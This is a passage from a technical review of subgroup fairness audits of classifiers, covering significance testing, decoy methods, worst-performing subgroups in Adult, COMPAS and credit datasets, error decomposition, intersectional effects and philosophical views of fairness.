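The counts include both advantaged and disadvantaged subgroups. They also include some gaps twice, since a gap between men and women appears once for each sex. So 27 of 35 does not mean that the classifier disadvantages most subgroups in COMPAS.

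The result for German credit is not evidence of equal treatment, because the audit had only about 350 people with a positive label. To measure how often the method misses a real gap, the researchers generated artificial data in which the classifier found 85% of the positives overall, but only 70% in some subgroups. The method detected this 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when a subgroup had five positives, and in about 95% when it had 120. In a related test, it flagged 11% of the subgroups that had a real gap and about six positives, and 7% of subgroups that had no gap, so it hardly distinguishes the two at that size.

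The paper recommends treating a subgroup whose gap is not statistically significant as unresolved, and publishing its raw gap, interval and size alongside the score. If there is reason to suspect harm, it suggests collecting more data, pooling similar subgroups, or examining how the classifier reaches its decisions.

Reacting to noise can also make a classifier less informative. The paper's main purpose is to train classifiers with a penalty that applies mostly to well-supported gaps. On German credit, penalising every gap made the classifier's probabilities about as uninformative as giving everyone a score of 0.5. The version that took significance into account kept them almost as good as an unpenalised classifier's.

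### Decoys

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, estimate the effect of chance by adding fake subgroups to the audit. They tested their method, JANUS, on a language model's answers to questions, but it needs only a list of errors and some yes-or-no attributes, which are also available when auditing a tabular classifier.

JANUS begins by splitting the data into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each attribute, it calculates the difference in error rates between those who have the attribute and those who do not. It then creates decoys by shuffling an attribute's values at random among the records, which keeps the subgroup's size the same but breaks any link with the errors. If there are $L$ real attributes and $K$ decoys, and $R$ real attributes and $D$ decoys show a difference of at least $\tau$, the estimated share of false findings is

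$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{R(\tau)}.$$

Suppose six of ten real attributes pass a threshold of 20 points, along with 8 of 200 decoys. Since 4% of the decoys pass, we would expect about 0.4 of the ten real attributes to pass by chance, which is 7% of the six that did. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is 10% or less. It reports an attribute only if the holdout set shows a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction.

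The main test used 160 questions that required the model to look up codes in tables. JANUS confirmed six of ten attributes. The largest difference was by number of lookups, with an error rate of 65% on questions that needed three and 7.5% on those that needed one. JANUS confirmed no attributes on samples from two public question sets. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with the same 10% limit and holdout check, gave identical results on all three sets of questions.

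The selection effect also appears in one of the public samples. In a separate analysis, 20 attributes had a difference of at least 10 points in the discovery set, but only one exceeded a threshold based on the decoys, and its difference fell from 36 points in the discovery set to 5 in the holdout set. SliceLine, the exact search by Sagadeeva and Boehm, found a subgroup in the same sample with an error rate of 93%, compared with 51% overall. JANUS confirmed no pattern in that sample, but it did not test SliceLine's combination of three attributes, so its result does not show that the 93% arose by chance.

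To measure false alarms, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times so that no real pattern remained. JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 3% to 9% of cases, depending on the sample, compared with 1% to 2% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Most of the excess on the worst sample came from using too few decoys. Raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut that sample's rate from 8.4% to 3.7%.

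JANUS also misses most moderate differences in samples this small. With 80 records in each set, it confirmed a true difference of 15 points in about 9% of simulations, and the difference had to be about 36 points for that rate to reach 80%. JANUS requires a difference of at least 10 points in the holdout set, so more data will not help it confirm a smaller one.

Repantis and colleagues do not claim that JANUS is better than standard tests, and JANUS does not guarantee a limit on the false discovery rate. Exact p-values are easy to calculate for accuracy and error rates, so an auditor has little reason to prefer decoys to Benjamini–Hochberg with a holdout check for those metrics.

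## The worst subgroups found in income, recidivism and credit data

Audits of the same dataset can find completely different worst subgroups. For Adult, the published answers include white men in their fifties, a set of 20 people in their early thirties, and everyone who is married. Most of the disagreement arises because the audits use different criteria, subgroup families, classifiers and records, but some comes from faults in the data.

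### One method on 18 datasets

In the broadest comparison, Himmelreich and colleagues trained XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees, on 18 datasets and calculated accuracy for every cell. They also identified the cells whose 90% intervals had the lowest upper end (the optimist's choice) and those with the lowest lower end (the pessimist's choice).

| Dataset | Lowest accuracy | Lowest upper end | Lowest lower end |
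|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | White men in their fifties (4,256 people): 80.2% | The same men: 81.2% | Men in their sixties of "other" race (10 people): 69.0% |
| COMPAS | Native American men aged 25 to 45 (6 people): 94.4% | Black men aged 25 to 45 (1,563 people): 99.4% | The same six men: 79.1% |
| German credit | Divorced or separated men aged 25 or under (2 people): 66.7% | Single men over 25 (492 people): 94.4% | The same two men: 12.0% |
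| Taiwan credit default | Men in their forties (2,771 people): 80.8% | The same men: 82.0% | Women in their seventies (12 people): 69.7% |

The subgroup chosen by the pessimistic criterion can have fairly high observed accuracy. The interval for the ten men in Adult implies that the models were right in 26 of 30 predictions, or 87%, which is higher than for white men in their fifties. For the twelve women in the Taiwan data, they were right in 31 of 36 predictions, or 86%.

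All three rules picked the same subgroup in seven of the 18 datasets, and each of those subgroups had more than 100 people. The rules never all agreed in the eight datasets where the least accurate subgroup had fewer than 100. Agreement is therefore a quick sign that a finding doesn't depend on a handful of records, but it doesn't prove that the subgroup is the worst.

The next table gives the least accurate subgroup in the other datasets with subgroups based on race, sex or age.

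| Dataset | Subgroup | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLSY, a US survey of young people | Girls under 18 recorded as Greek | 2 | 66.7% |
| Bank marketing | Customers aged 24 or under | 809 | 77.7% |
| Heart disease | Women over 54 | 103 | 91.6% |
| Student grades in Portuguese | Male students aged 18 or over | 73 | 94.1% |
| MEPS, panel 19 | White women in their eighties | 184 | 94.7% |
| MEPS, panel 20 | Non-white women in their eighties | 146 | 94.7% |
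| MEPS, panel 21 | Non-white women in their eighties | 142 | 95.8% |
| Titanic passengers | Women in their sixties | 10 | 96.7% |
| Student grades in mathematics | Male students under 18 | 134 | 96.8% |
| Ricci promotion exams | White candidates | 68 | 99.0% |
| COMPAS, violent offences only | Black women under 25 | 95 | 99.3% |

The remaining three datasets cover nursery school applications, grouped by the parents' occupation; teaching assistants, grouped by whether they are native English speakers; and US communities, grouped by whether more than 6% of residents are black.

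### How far to trust these accuracies

Each accuracy is an average over three models. For the six Native American men in COMPAS, the models got 17 of 18 predictions right (94.4%), so a single error made them the worst-performing subgroup.

Himmelreich and colleagues also scored each model on everyone, including the two thirds of the records it had trained on. A subgroup's reported accuracy is therefore

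$$m(G)=\tfrac{2}{3}\,m_{\text{train}}(G)+\tfrac{1}{3}\,m_{\text{new}}(G),$$

where $m_{\text{train}}$ is the accuracy on people a model trained on and $m_{\text{new}}$ is the accuracy on people it did not.

The models were right in four of six predictions about the two men in the German credit data. This could be because they were right about each man whenever he was in the training data and wrong whenever he was not. If so, their accuracy on new data would be zero for these two men. The published figures don't show whether this happened.

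For a larger subgroup, such as the 492 single men in German credit, the formula gives a useful limit. Their interval implies an accuracy of about 92.5%. Even if the models were right about every man they trained on, they must have been right about at least 77% of the men they didn't train on. That is plausible, since a neural network in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* was 73% accurate on held-out German credit records.

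The same calculation for COMPAS gives an implausibly high accuracy. The models were about 99.0% accurate on the 1,563 black men aged 25 to 45, so they must have been correct for at least 97% of the men they had not trained on. The commercial COMPAS score is correct for 65% of defendants, and a neural network trained with a fairness penalty in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* was correct for 63% of held-out defendants. Scoring on training records cannot explain a difference this large. Presumably the models had access to columns that revealed the outcome, such as details of a later arrest. Himmelreich and colleagues dropped two other datasets, on law students and speed dating, because their models were 100% accurate on them.

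The COMPAS results are therefore not good evidence about which defendants a realistic classifier serves worst.

### Adult with attributes such as marriage and education

Siegl and colleagues also used XGBoost on Adult, but they searched subgroups defined by up to four conditions on any attribute. They searched data on 11,305 people for subgroups of at least 20. The table compares the five worst subgroups from a plain search by AUC with those from the full SubROC method, which gives weight to size and class balance, penalises redundant subgroups and tests for significance. The overall AUC was 0.83.

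| Rank | Plain search | People | AUC | Full method | People | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aged 30 to 33, vocational degree, not in a family | 20 | 0.00 | Married people | 5,280 | 0.75 |
| 2 | The same 20 people | 20 | 0.00 | Husbands | 4,638 | 0.76 |
| 3 | Divorced, some college, a certain range of survey weights | 30 | 0.03 | People who work 55 or more hours a week | 1,210 | 0.75 |
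| 4 | The same 30 people | 30 | 0.03 | Wives | 554 | 0.73 |
| 5 | Aged 26 to 29, master's degree, never married | 26 | 0.04 | People with capital gains below $114 | 10,331 | 0.81 |

The plain search's five results cover only three distinct sets of people, because Adult records education both in words and as a number. Each set contains one person who earned more than $50,000, and in the set of 20 the classifier ranked that person least likely to earn that much. One set also depends on the survey weight, the number of people in the population that a record stands for. None of the five results passed the significance test.

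Small subgroups did sometimes pass, however. When Siegl and colleagues kept the 100 worst subgroups from the plain search instead of five, 14 passed, none of them in the top five. The five worst of these 14 had 25 people on average, and their AUC was about 0.80 below the overall figure.

With the full method, 77 of the 100 highest-ranked subgroups passed. Married people and husbands ranked first and second, as they also did by PR AUC and by average ranking loss. But three of the five results largely describe the same problem, because husbands and wives together make up 98% of the married people. Wives have the lowest AUC of the five but rank fourth because there are fewer of them. People with low capital gains are 91% of everyone in the search, so they are barely a subgroup.

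None of the top five subgroups is defined by race, and sex appears only in the words "husband" and "wife". Marriage and working hours produced higher scores with these weights, but the classifier may still treat races unequally.

Two other audits of Adult can't be compared directly with these AUC results. Kearns and colleagues looked for gaps in false positive rates, weighted by group size. They defined groups by threshold functions of age, race and sex, so a group may have no short name. Across their four datasets, they could reduce these gaps substantially with only a mild loss of accuracy. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* tested gaps in the true positive rate.

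### False positives in COMPAS

"COMPAS" can mean either the commercial score or the dataset that ProPublica published. Himmelreich and colleagues trained new models on the dataset. Boxer and colleagues audited the score itself, using 6,172 defendants and counting a score of 5 or more as high-risk.

Their method, Conditional Bias Scan, compares parts of a protected class with similar people outside it. They treated each attribute value in turn as the protected class, including values the law does not protect, such as "six or more prior offences". The table shows five of the false-positive results, ordered by strength of evidence. The number of people includes only those who did not reoffend.

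| Protected class | Subgroup found | People | False positive rate | Rate in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | Under-25s arrested for a felony | 403 | 55% | 29% (older people arrested for a felony) |
| Six or more prior offences | The whole class | 349 | 66% | 26% (everyone else) |
| Black | Black men | 1,168 | 44% | 19% (other men) |
| Women | Women with six or more prior offences | 40 | 80% | 65% (men with as many) |
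| Men | Asian and Hispanic men | 286 | 21% | 5% (Asian and Hispanic women) |

The worst subgroup in this table depends on how the auditor ranks the subgroups. The evidence is strongest for under-25s arrested for a felony. People with six or more prior offences have the widest gap, 40 percentage points. Women with six or more prior offences have the highest false positive rate, but there are only 40 of them.

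Asian and Hispanic men have a false positive rate below the overall rate of 30%. Conditional Bias Scan reports them because the rate is even lower for Asian and Hispanic women. A subgroup it reports therefore does worse than its comparison group, but may still do better than the population overall.

The result for black men adds a little to what ProPublica found. In this sample, the false positive rate is 42% for all black defendants and 20% for everyone else. Restricting both groups to men widens the gap from 22 percentage points to 25.

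The choice of threshold matters much more. With the stricter threshold that Pastor and colleagues used, the false positive rate for black men was only 15.0%. Both papers found a higher rate for black men than average, but the size of the disparity differed.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* reports significant gaps in about 27 of 35 COMPAS subgroups, using a new neural network and a different criterion, the true positive rate. When the network was trained on 20% of the records instead of half, 29 subgroups had significant gaps. A higher true positive rate means that the network labels a larger share of a group's reoffenders as risky, so an auditor has to decide whether a high or a low rate counts as the disadvantage.

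### The two credit datasets

No audit has found convincing evidence of a badly served subgroup in the German credit dataset. Siegl and colleagues searched it using AUC, PR AUC and average ranking loss, and no subgroup passed the significance test on any of these measures, with or without the adjustments. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also found almost no significant gaps.

The small number of records is one reason. Another is that classifiers learn little from this dataset. The network's accuracy is 73%, only slightly above the 70% it would get by labeling everyone a good risk. A classifier that gives nearly everyone the same label has little opportunity to treat subgroups differently.

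In the Taiwan credit data, which has 30 times as many records, none of the 100 worst subgroups from the plain AUC search passed the test. With the full method, 38 of 100 passed, and the five worst had an AUC 0.12 below the overall figure on average. When the search used PR AUC, 17 of 100 passed. When it used average ranking loss, it found no subgroups, because none had a higher loss than the dataset as a whole.

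Himmelreich and colleagues' subgroup of men in their forties is large, so its accuracy of 80.8% is a fairly precise estimate for those models and records. For comparison, always predicting "no default" would be right for 78% of all card holders. Neither audit covers race or ethnicity, which the dataset does not record.

### Comparing datasets with each other

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* allows a partial check on whether COMPAS is the least fair of these datasets and German credit the fairest, as appears to be the case. It used the same type of network and the same criterion on the four familiar datasets and on ACS Public Coverage, a US census dataset where the task is to predict whether a person has public health insurance. The table gives the mean significant excess, which is the part of the gap in true positive rates that chance can't easily explain, averaged over subgroups. The number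 of positives per subgroup is approximate.

| Dataset | Protected attributes | Subgroups | People with a positive label per subgroup | Mean significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race, sex, age | 35 | 36 | 12.9 points |
| ACS Public Coverage | Race, sex, age | 71 | 104 | 9.0 points |
| Adult | Race, sex, age, born in the US or not | 221 | 40 | 2.0 points |
| Taiwan credit default | Sex, education, marital status, age | 246 | 12 | 0.6 points |
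| German credit | Sex, age, foreign worker | 31 | 11 | 0.1 points |

The two credit datasets have the lowest excess, but they also have the fewest positives per subgroup, so their low figures are not evidence that the classifiers were fair. COMPAS and Adult average similar numbers of positives per subgroup, so the difference between 12.9 and 2.0 points is harder to attribute to sample size. It probably reflects larger gaps in COMPAS, although both datasets contain some very small subgroups that the averages hide.

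### The choice of classifier

These figures depend on the classifier as well as the dataset. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also tested several methods meant to make classifiers fairer. On COMPAS, its own method cut the mean significant excess from 12.9 points to 5.1. With adversarial debiasing, an older method, the excess was still 10.3 points at the best setting.

Some of these methods produced a larger excess than an ordinary network did. Exponentiated gradient retrains a classifier repeatedly until chosen groups have similar error rates. On Adult, its lowest excess was 3.4 points, compared with 2.0 for the ordinary network. On German credit, a method called prejudice remover had an excess of at least 1.0 point, compared with 0.1 for the ordinary network.

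A low excess can also come from a poor classifier. On the Taiwan data, exponentiated gradient reduced the excess from 0.6 points to 0.3, but its AUC was only 0.61, compared with 0.76 for the paper's method. The extreme case is a classifier that labels everyone the same way. When the researchers set the threshold for predicting reoffending in COMPAS at 0.1 or 0.2, the network was 50% accurate, no better than such a classifier, and the gaps between subgroups almost disappeared.

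Results can differ even for the same type of classifier. The excess for an ordinary network on Adult was 4.1 points in a smaller comparison with ten runs, but 2.0 points in the main experiment. Differences of a point or two between published audits may therefore reflect the training setup more than the population.

### Faults in the datasets

Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge criticism of some of these datasets, citing two papers from 2021, *Retiring Adult* and *It's COMPASlicated*, but argue that the datasets are still suitable for testing a fairness measure. The datasets' faults matter more for finding out which people a classifier serves badly.

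The label in **Adult** records only whether a person earned more than $50,000 in the early 1990s. In the records that Siegl and colleagues searched, 45% of married people earned more than that, compared with 7% of everyone else. Always answering "no" would be right for 55% of married people and 93% of the others. With a higher threshold, "no" would be right for more married people, and the worst subgroup might be a different one. An auditor can't test this with Adult because it doesn't include actual incomes. *Retiring Adult* offers replacement datasets built from newer census surveys, including ACS Public Coverage.

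The label in the COMPAS data is a new arrest rather than a new offence, so an apparent false positive may be a person who reoffended without being caught. If such cases are more common in one subgroup, its measured false positive rate will be too high relative to the others.

The versions of the dataset also differ. The one in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* has 4,966 defendants, half of whom reoffended. All of them are black or white, so an audit of this version could not have found anything about Native American men. Even in the version with 6,172 defendants that Boxer and colleagues used, only six Native American defendants did not reoffend, so a false positive rate for them would be almost meaningless.

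**German credit.** The original dataset has only 1,000 records and mislabels its combined code for sex and marital status. According to the corrected version, *South German Credit*, the men labeled single were married or widowed, so the 492 "single men over 25" in the first table of this section are probably not single. The code for women also includes single men. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* derived each person's sex from the combined code, so its German credit results for men and women do not really compare the two sexes.

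### What to hold fixed in a comparison

To attribute a difference between two audits to one cause, such as the criterion, an auditor needs to keep the following the same:

- **The records.** This includes how the researchers handled missing values and whether they removed people to balance the labels, as Kearns and colleagues did with Adult.
- **The label and which value is positive.** Siegl and colleagues treated a low income in Adult as positive, while *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* treated a high income as positive. Swapping the two leaves AUC unchanged but turns false positives into false negatives and changes PR AUC.
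- **The subgroup family.** In German credit, Himmelreich and colleagues divided ages at 25, while *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* used under 30, 30 to 50, and over 50. The two audits could not have found the same age group.
- **The criterion and threshold.** For COMPAS, a change of threshold alone moved the false positive rate for black men from 44% to 15%.
- **The classifier and its training data.** If the aim is to compare audit methods, the simplest solution is to run them on the same saved predictions.
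- **The scoring.** Both audits should use held-out data. Otherwise, the one with the classifier that memorises more will report better results, especially on small datasets.
- **The treatment of small subgroups.** This covers the size floor, any weighting by size, and the correction for multiple tests.

If the criterion weights subgroups by size, each subgroup's share of the data must also stay the same. Himmelreich and colleagues trained models on increasing numbers of records from small subgroups and measured each subgroup's size-weighted accuracy gap. In the Adult and bank marketing data, every gap grew with the subgroup's share of the data. Two samples from the same population could therefore give different worst subgroups only because one survey recruited more members of a minority.

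Few published comparisons meet all these conditions. Siegl and colleagues' two searches of the Adult dataset come close, since they used the same records, classifier and conditions. The change from 20 people to 5,280 therefore came from how the searches scored and filtered subgroups.

The three MEPS panels cover different people but were audited with the same method. In all three, accuracy was lowest for a subgroup of women in their eighties (142 to 184 people), who were white in one panel and non-white in the other two. The result for age and sex is therefore more reliable than most findings from a single dataset, but the evidence about race is inconsistent.

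## Why the worst subgroup does badly and whether that is unfair

In all three MEPS panels, the models were least accurate for women in their eighties, but the accuracies alone are not enough to explain why. It may be hard to predict from the survey's questions which women of that age will have ten or more medical visits. The training data may have contained too few women of that age, or the models may have learned patterns that hold only for younger people. Some of the labels could also be wrong. Both the remedy and whether the low accuracy is unfair depend on the cause.

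### Four causes of low accuracy

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error rate into noise, bias and variance. They consider a developer who trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample of the same size. The best label for a person is the one that is right more often for people with the same recorded features.

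- Noise, $N$, is the chance that the best label is wrong.
- Bias, $B$, is 1 if most of the models give a label other than the best one, and 0 if they don't. It measures poor fit and has nothing to do with prejudice.
- Variance, $V$, is the share of models that disagree with the majority. It tends to be high when there are few training examples.

The expected error for one person is then

$$c_n N + B + c_v V,$$

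and the group's error rate is the average over its members. If a share $r$ of the models give the best label, $c_n$ is $2r-1$. The other weight, $c_v$, is 1 if the majority give the best label and −1 if they don't, because disagreement helps when the majority is wrong.

Suppose 70% of people with a certain woman's features have ten or more medical visits. The best label for her is "yes", which is wrong for 30% of such people, so the noise is 0.30.

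| Models that say "yes" | Weighted noise | Bias | Weighted variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 80% | 0.18 | 0 | 0.20 | 38% |
| 20% | −0.18 | 1 | −0.20 | 62% |

No classifier with these features can get below 30%. The rest of the error in the lower two rows comes from the model or its training data. (Chen and colleagues write that noise cancels out when an auditor compares two models. For accuracy this is only roughly true, because the weight on the noise depends on the model.)

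The decomposition treats the recorded labels as correct, and Chen and colleagues left biased labels out of their study. Random labeling mistakes count as noise, which *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) defines as the error that arises when labels for the same data point disagree. If a classifier classifies 90% of a subgroup correctly but a random 10% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

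Systematic label errors are harder to notice. If police rarely catch reoffenders in one district, a classifier can learn to predict "no arrest" for everyone there. Its measured accuracy there will be high, even though it is wrong about many people who did reoffend. Wrong labels can make a classifier look better on a subgroup than it is, as well as worse.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
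| Outcomes are hard to predict (noise) | People with nearly identical features have different labels | Record more informative features |
| Too few training examples (variance) | Models trained on different samples disagree, and more records reduce the error | Collect more records from the subgroup |
| Poor fit (bias) | A more flexible model does better on held-out data | Change the model |
| Wrong labels | A second source, such as a manual check, contradicts the labels | Correct the labels or predict a different outcome |

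### Evidence that separates the causes

To find out whether more records would help, Chen and colleagues train models on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error:

$$\text{error}(n) = a\,n^{-b} + d.$$

The constant $d$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. Suppose a subgroup's error is 30% with 100 records, 22% with 400 and 18% with 1,600. Each fourfold increase in records reduces the error by half as much as the one before, so the error levels off at $d$ = 14%. More records could remove at most another 4 points, and going lower would take better features or a better model.

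Chen and colleagues trained a random forest on the Adult dataset without giving it anyone's sex. Its overall error rate was 8.5 ± 6.9 percentage points higher for men than for women. The false positive rate was 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women, while the false negative rate was 38.8% for men and 44.8% for women. The gap in false negative rates shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. But the fitted curves imply that unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates. The false positive gap is already about 8 points, so a shortage of records does not explain it.

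Noise is a more likely explanation. Chen and colleagues looked at how often people with similar features had different labels, and estimated that the lowest achievable error was 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women. A higher error for men is credible, because far fewer women in Adult earn more than $50,000, so "no" is a safer guess for them. The amounts are much less certain, because another of their methods put the lowest achievable error for men at no more than 4%, which contradicts the 10–19% range.

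They also looked for places where better features might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-income women but only 16% of high-income men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of the women and 46% of the men. One possible reason is that the recorded features explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, more detailed job categories could narrow the gap. In their preliminary tests, training a separate model for each group raised error in both groups because each model had fewer records to learn from.

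In a second experiment, they predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients from doctors' and nurses' notes. Black and Hispanic patients had similar death rates, 10.9% and 10.3%, but very different error rates, so the base rate cannot be the whole explanation. The number of records cannot be either, because white patients made up 71% of the data and did not have the lowest error. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Some of that range may be due to chance, since some groups were small. There were only about 570 Asian patients, for example, across all illnesses.

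A third experiment predicted book ratings from the text of reviews. The mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women, and the curves suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented sex could eliminate the difference.

When Himmelreich and colleagues trained models on growing shares of the worst subgroup's records, accuracy on the subgroup generally rose, which suggests that having too few examples was part of the problem. Accuracy changed most erratically on German credit and the NLSY survey, where the subgroup had only one or two members.

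These experiments are weaker evidence about causes than Chen and colleagues' curves, because the accuracies were measured partly on records that the models had trained on. The rise in the lower end of each interval is not evidence about causes, because the lower end rises with the number of people even if the model has not improved. At an accuracy of 80%, for example, it is 59% with 10 people and 73% with 100.

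### Whether the combination itself matters

A classifier may do badly on black women because it does somewhat badly on women and somewhat badly on black people. Or it may have a problem with black women in particular. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, distinguish the two by an interaction effect. For error rates $e$, it is

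$$\Delta = e(\text{black women}) - e(\text{black men}) - e(\text{white women}) + e(\text{white men}).$$

If the two disadvantages simply add up, $\Delta$ is zero. In *Gender Shades*, Microsoft's face analysis service had an error rate of 1.7% for lighter-skinned women and 6.0% for darker-skinned men. Simple addition would put the rate for darker-skinned women at 7.7% at most, but it was 20.8%, so the combination accounts for at least 13 percentage points.

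Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM GerryMandering* that many audits of language models use a weaker test, which reports intersectional bias whenever a combination of attributes fares worse than each attribute alone. Suppose a language model rates women 3 points higher than men on anxiety, and Muslims 4 points higher than Hindus on depression. A Muslim woman's ratings are then $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ points from a Hindu man's, further than either attribute alone would put them, even though the combination has no effect of its own.

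Rahul and colleagues compare each combination with an additive baseline instead:

1. Fit a linear regression to the model's answers, with one coefficient for each value of each attribute and none for combinations.
2. Subtract the predicted answers from the actual ones and average the remainders for each combination. The size of this average is the combination's distance from the baseline.
3. Make 2,000 artificial datasets by randomly reversing the signs of the remainders. This keeps the effect of each attribute but cancels any effect of combinations.
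4. Standardise the distances to allow for group size, and flag a combination if its distance exceeds the largest one in 95% of the artificial datasets.

They tested both approaches on 150 synthetic datasets in which no combination had an effect of its own. The usual test flagged 66.1 combinations per dataset on average, and the additive test flagged 0.09. When they planted real effects, the additive test found 84% of them. It was less reliable when answers were rounded to a questionnaire's scale, and raised a false alarm in 20% of those datasets.

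In the same study, 13 open language models rated 10,000 invented Indian people on traits such as anxiety. Of 738 pairs of attribute values, the usual test flagged 52 per model on average (7.1%) and the additive test flagged 22 (3.0%). Only about nine pairs were flagged by both, so switching to the additive test removed more than four fifths of the usual test's findings and added about 13 new ones. The largest effects involved gender identity combined with sexual orientation, although their direction changed with the wording of the prompt.

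These percentages describe how language models rate fictional people and do not apply to the accuracy of classifiers on tabular data. Rahul and colleagues could also include enough people with nearly every combination of demographic traits, which an auditor of real records cannot do.

Another difficulty is that whether race and gender interact depends on how error rates are compared. Suppose the error rate is 5% for white men, 10% for white women, 20% for black men and 40% for black women. If the two disadvantages simply added, the rate for black women would be 25%, so the combination seems to matter. But being a woman doubles the error rate for both races, so there is no interaction when the rates are compared as ratios.

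Kanubala and Valera generated loan applications to see what existing fairness measures respond to. The measures, including the size-weighted gap, were higher when race and sex affected decisions separately than when only their combination did. The comparison is not quite even, because the separate effects applied to three quarters of the applicants, while the combined effect applied only to the quarter who were black women.

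An additive shortfall still matters to the people who bear it, since a black woman faces both the shortfall for women and the one for black people. Knowing whether the shortfall is additive is more useful for choosing a remedy. If it is, fixing the classifier for women and for black people will also fix it for black women. If it isn't, the developer may need more data on black women specifically.

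### From "lowest accuracy" to "unfair"

An auditor who calls a classifier unfair because of its worst subgroup relies on an argument like this:

1. The classifier has the lowest observed accuracy on this subgroup.
2. It would also do worse on other people like them.
3. Less accurate decisions leave the subgroup's members worse off.
4. Someone could have avoided the shortfall at a reasonable cost.
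5. An avoidable disadvantage that falls on such a group is unfair.

A small subgroup's observed accuracy may be low by chance, in which case it would not generalize to other people in the subgroup. A test on held-out data can settle whether it was chance.

Lower accuracy also does not necessarily hurt anyone. In COMPAS, a wrongly low score benefits the defendant. The auditor can measure only harmful mistakes instead, but this may change which subgroup is the worst, as it did in the hospital example.

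Whether the shortfall was avoidable depends on its cause. If the outcomes are noisy, the developer can say that no model would have done better with the same features. Chen and colleagues prove a related result: if two groups differ in noise, no model can have equal expected error rates in both unless it gets more information or makes extra, avoidable mistakes. But people chose those features and decided to use the classifier on people whose outcomes it could not predict. A hospital could collect another measurement or send those patients to a doctor. These options have drawbacks, including a loss of privacy when the missing information is sensitive.

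The last premise requires a view about which groups matter. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, imagines a hiring algorithm that learns from a company's past employees. It favours Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees over Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees, which might be a coincidence. It also gives Asian women low ratings, which reflect a history of discrimination at the company. The error rates could be the same in both cases. An auditor needs to know the history if by “unfair” they mean discriminatory, but not if they think any avoidable disadvantage is unfair.

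Face analysis is one of the clearer cases of unfairness. Misclassifying darker-skinned women has no obvious benefit for them, and Kim and colleagues greatly reduced such errors in their own model. The argument is much weaker for white men in their fifties, the least accurately classified subgroup in one audit of the Adult dataset, because nobody has shown that the errors harm these men or that a better model would remove the errors.

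### Equality, enough for everyone, and priority

Even if all these premises hold, people can disagree about what makes a classifier fair. Suppose a hospital can choose among three cancer-screening classifiers. Group A makes up 90% of its patients and group B the other 10%.

| Classifier | Cancers found in A | Cancers found in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| Levelled down | 80% | 80% | 0 |
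| Retrained | 94% | 86% | 8 points |

Someone who cares only about equality would choose the levelled-down classifier, which misses more cancers in A and finds no more in B. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many methods for making classifiers fairer produce results like this, because they reward a small gap however the developer achieves it. They object that levelling down harms people in A without benefiting anyone, and that it wastes an opportunity to help B. They think it can rarely be justified in practice.

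The objection is strongest in medicine, where correctly diagnosing one patient does not leave another worse off. It is weaker when people compete for the same jobs or loans. If a classifier recognises good applicants from group A more reliably than those from group B, its accuracy on A reduces the chances of B's applicants.

Another view is that everyone should have enough. If finding 85% of cancers is enough, only the retrained classifier is fair, and the remaining gap of 8 points doesn't matter. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose such minimum rates, which developers would meet by improving results for the groups that fall short. Himmelreich and colleagues also treat fairness as everyone having enough, since their measures give the highest accuracy $c$ that the classifier can be said to reach for every subgroup. It is hard to justify any particular minimum. If it were 75%, all three classifiers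 would pass, and fairness would give the hospital no reason to retrain.

The priority view holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. It favours the retrained classifier, because the gain for B counts for more than the small loss for A. It also ranks the current classifier above the levelled-down one. An audit that reports only the minimum cannot separate those two, since both find 80% of cancers in the worst group. In an extreme version, which Kanubala and Valera trace to the philosopher John Rawls, only the worst-off group counts. That version would justify a fall from 95% to 82% in A for a rise from 80% to 81% in B.

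The priority view concerns how well off people are, and a classifier's accuracy for a group is a poor guide to that. The subgroup with the lowest accuracy may be fairly privileged, as white men in their fifties probably are. A follower of the priority view would ask how much the errors harm each group and how well off its members were before the classifier made any decisions.

### Three requirements and the dispute over size weighting

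Himmelreich and colleagues propose three requirements for any measure of fairness across many subgroups.

Minimal justice requires that the standard be no lower for any group than for others, especially for groups that have faced discrimination. This requirement is weaker than the priority view because it gives disadvantaged groups equal weight rather than extra weight.

Consistent conceptualization requires a measure to follow its own definition of fairness without exceptions. Himmelreich and colleagues criticise an earlier measure for defining fairness as equality but allowing severe discrimination if it affects few enough people.

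Incentive compatibility means that nobody should be able to improve the result by collecting less data or by knowingly making wrong predictions. A rule that every group must receive positive labels at the same rate fails this requirement when base rates differ, because even a developer who knew every true label would have to give some people the wrong one.

Size weighting, which multiplies a subgroup's gap by its share of the data, conflicts with minimal justice. If the weighted gap is limited to 0.01, a subgroup with 20% of the data can have a gap of up to 5 percentage points, while one with 2% can have a gap of up to 50. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that this lowers the standard for many of the people fairness measures should protect.

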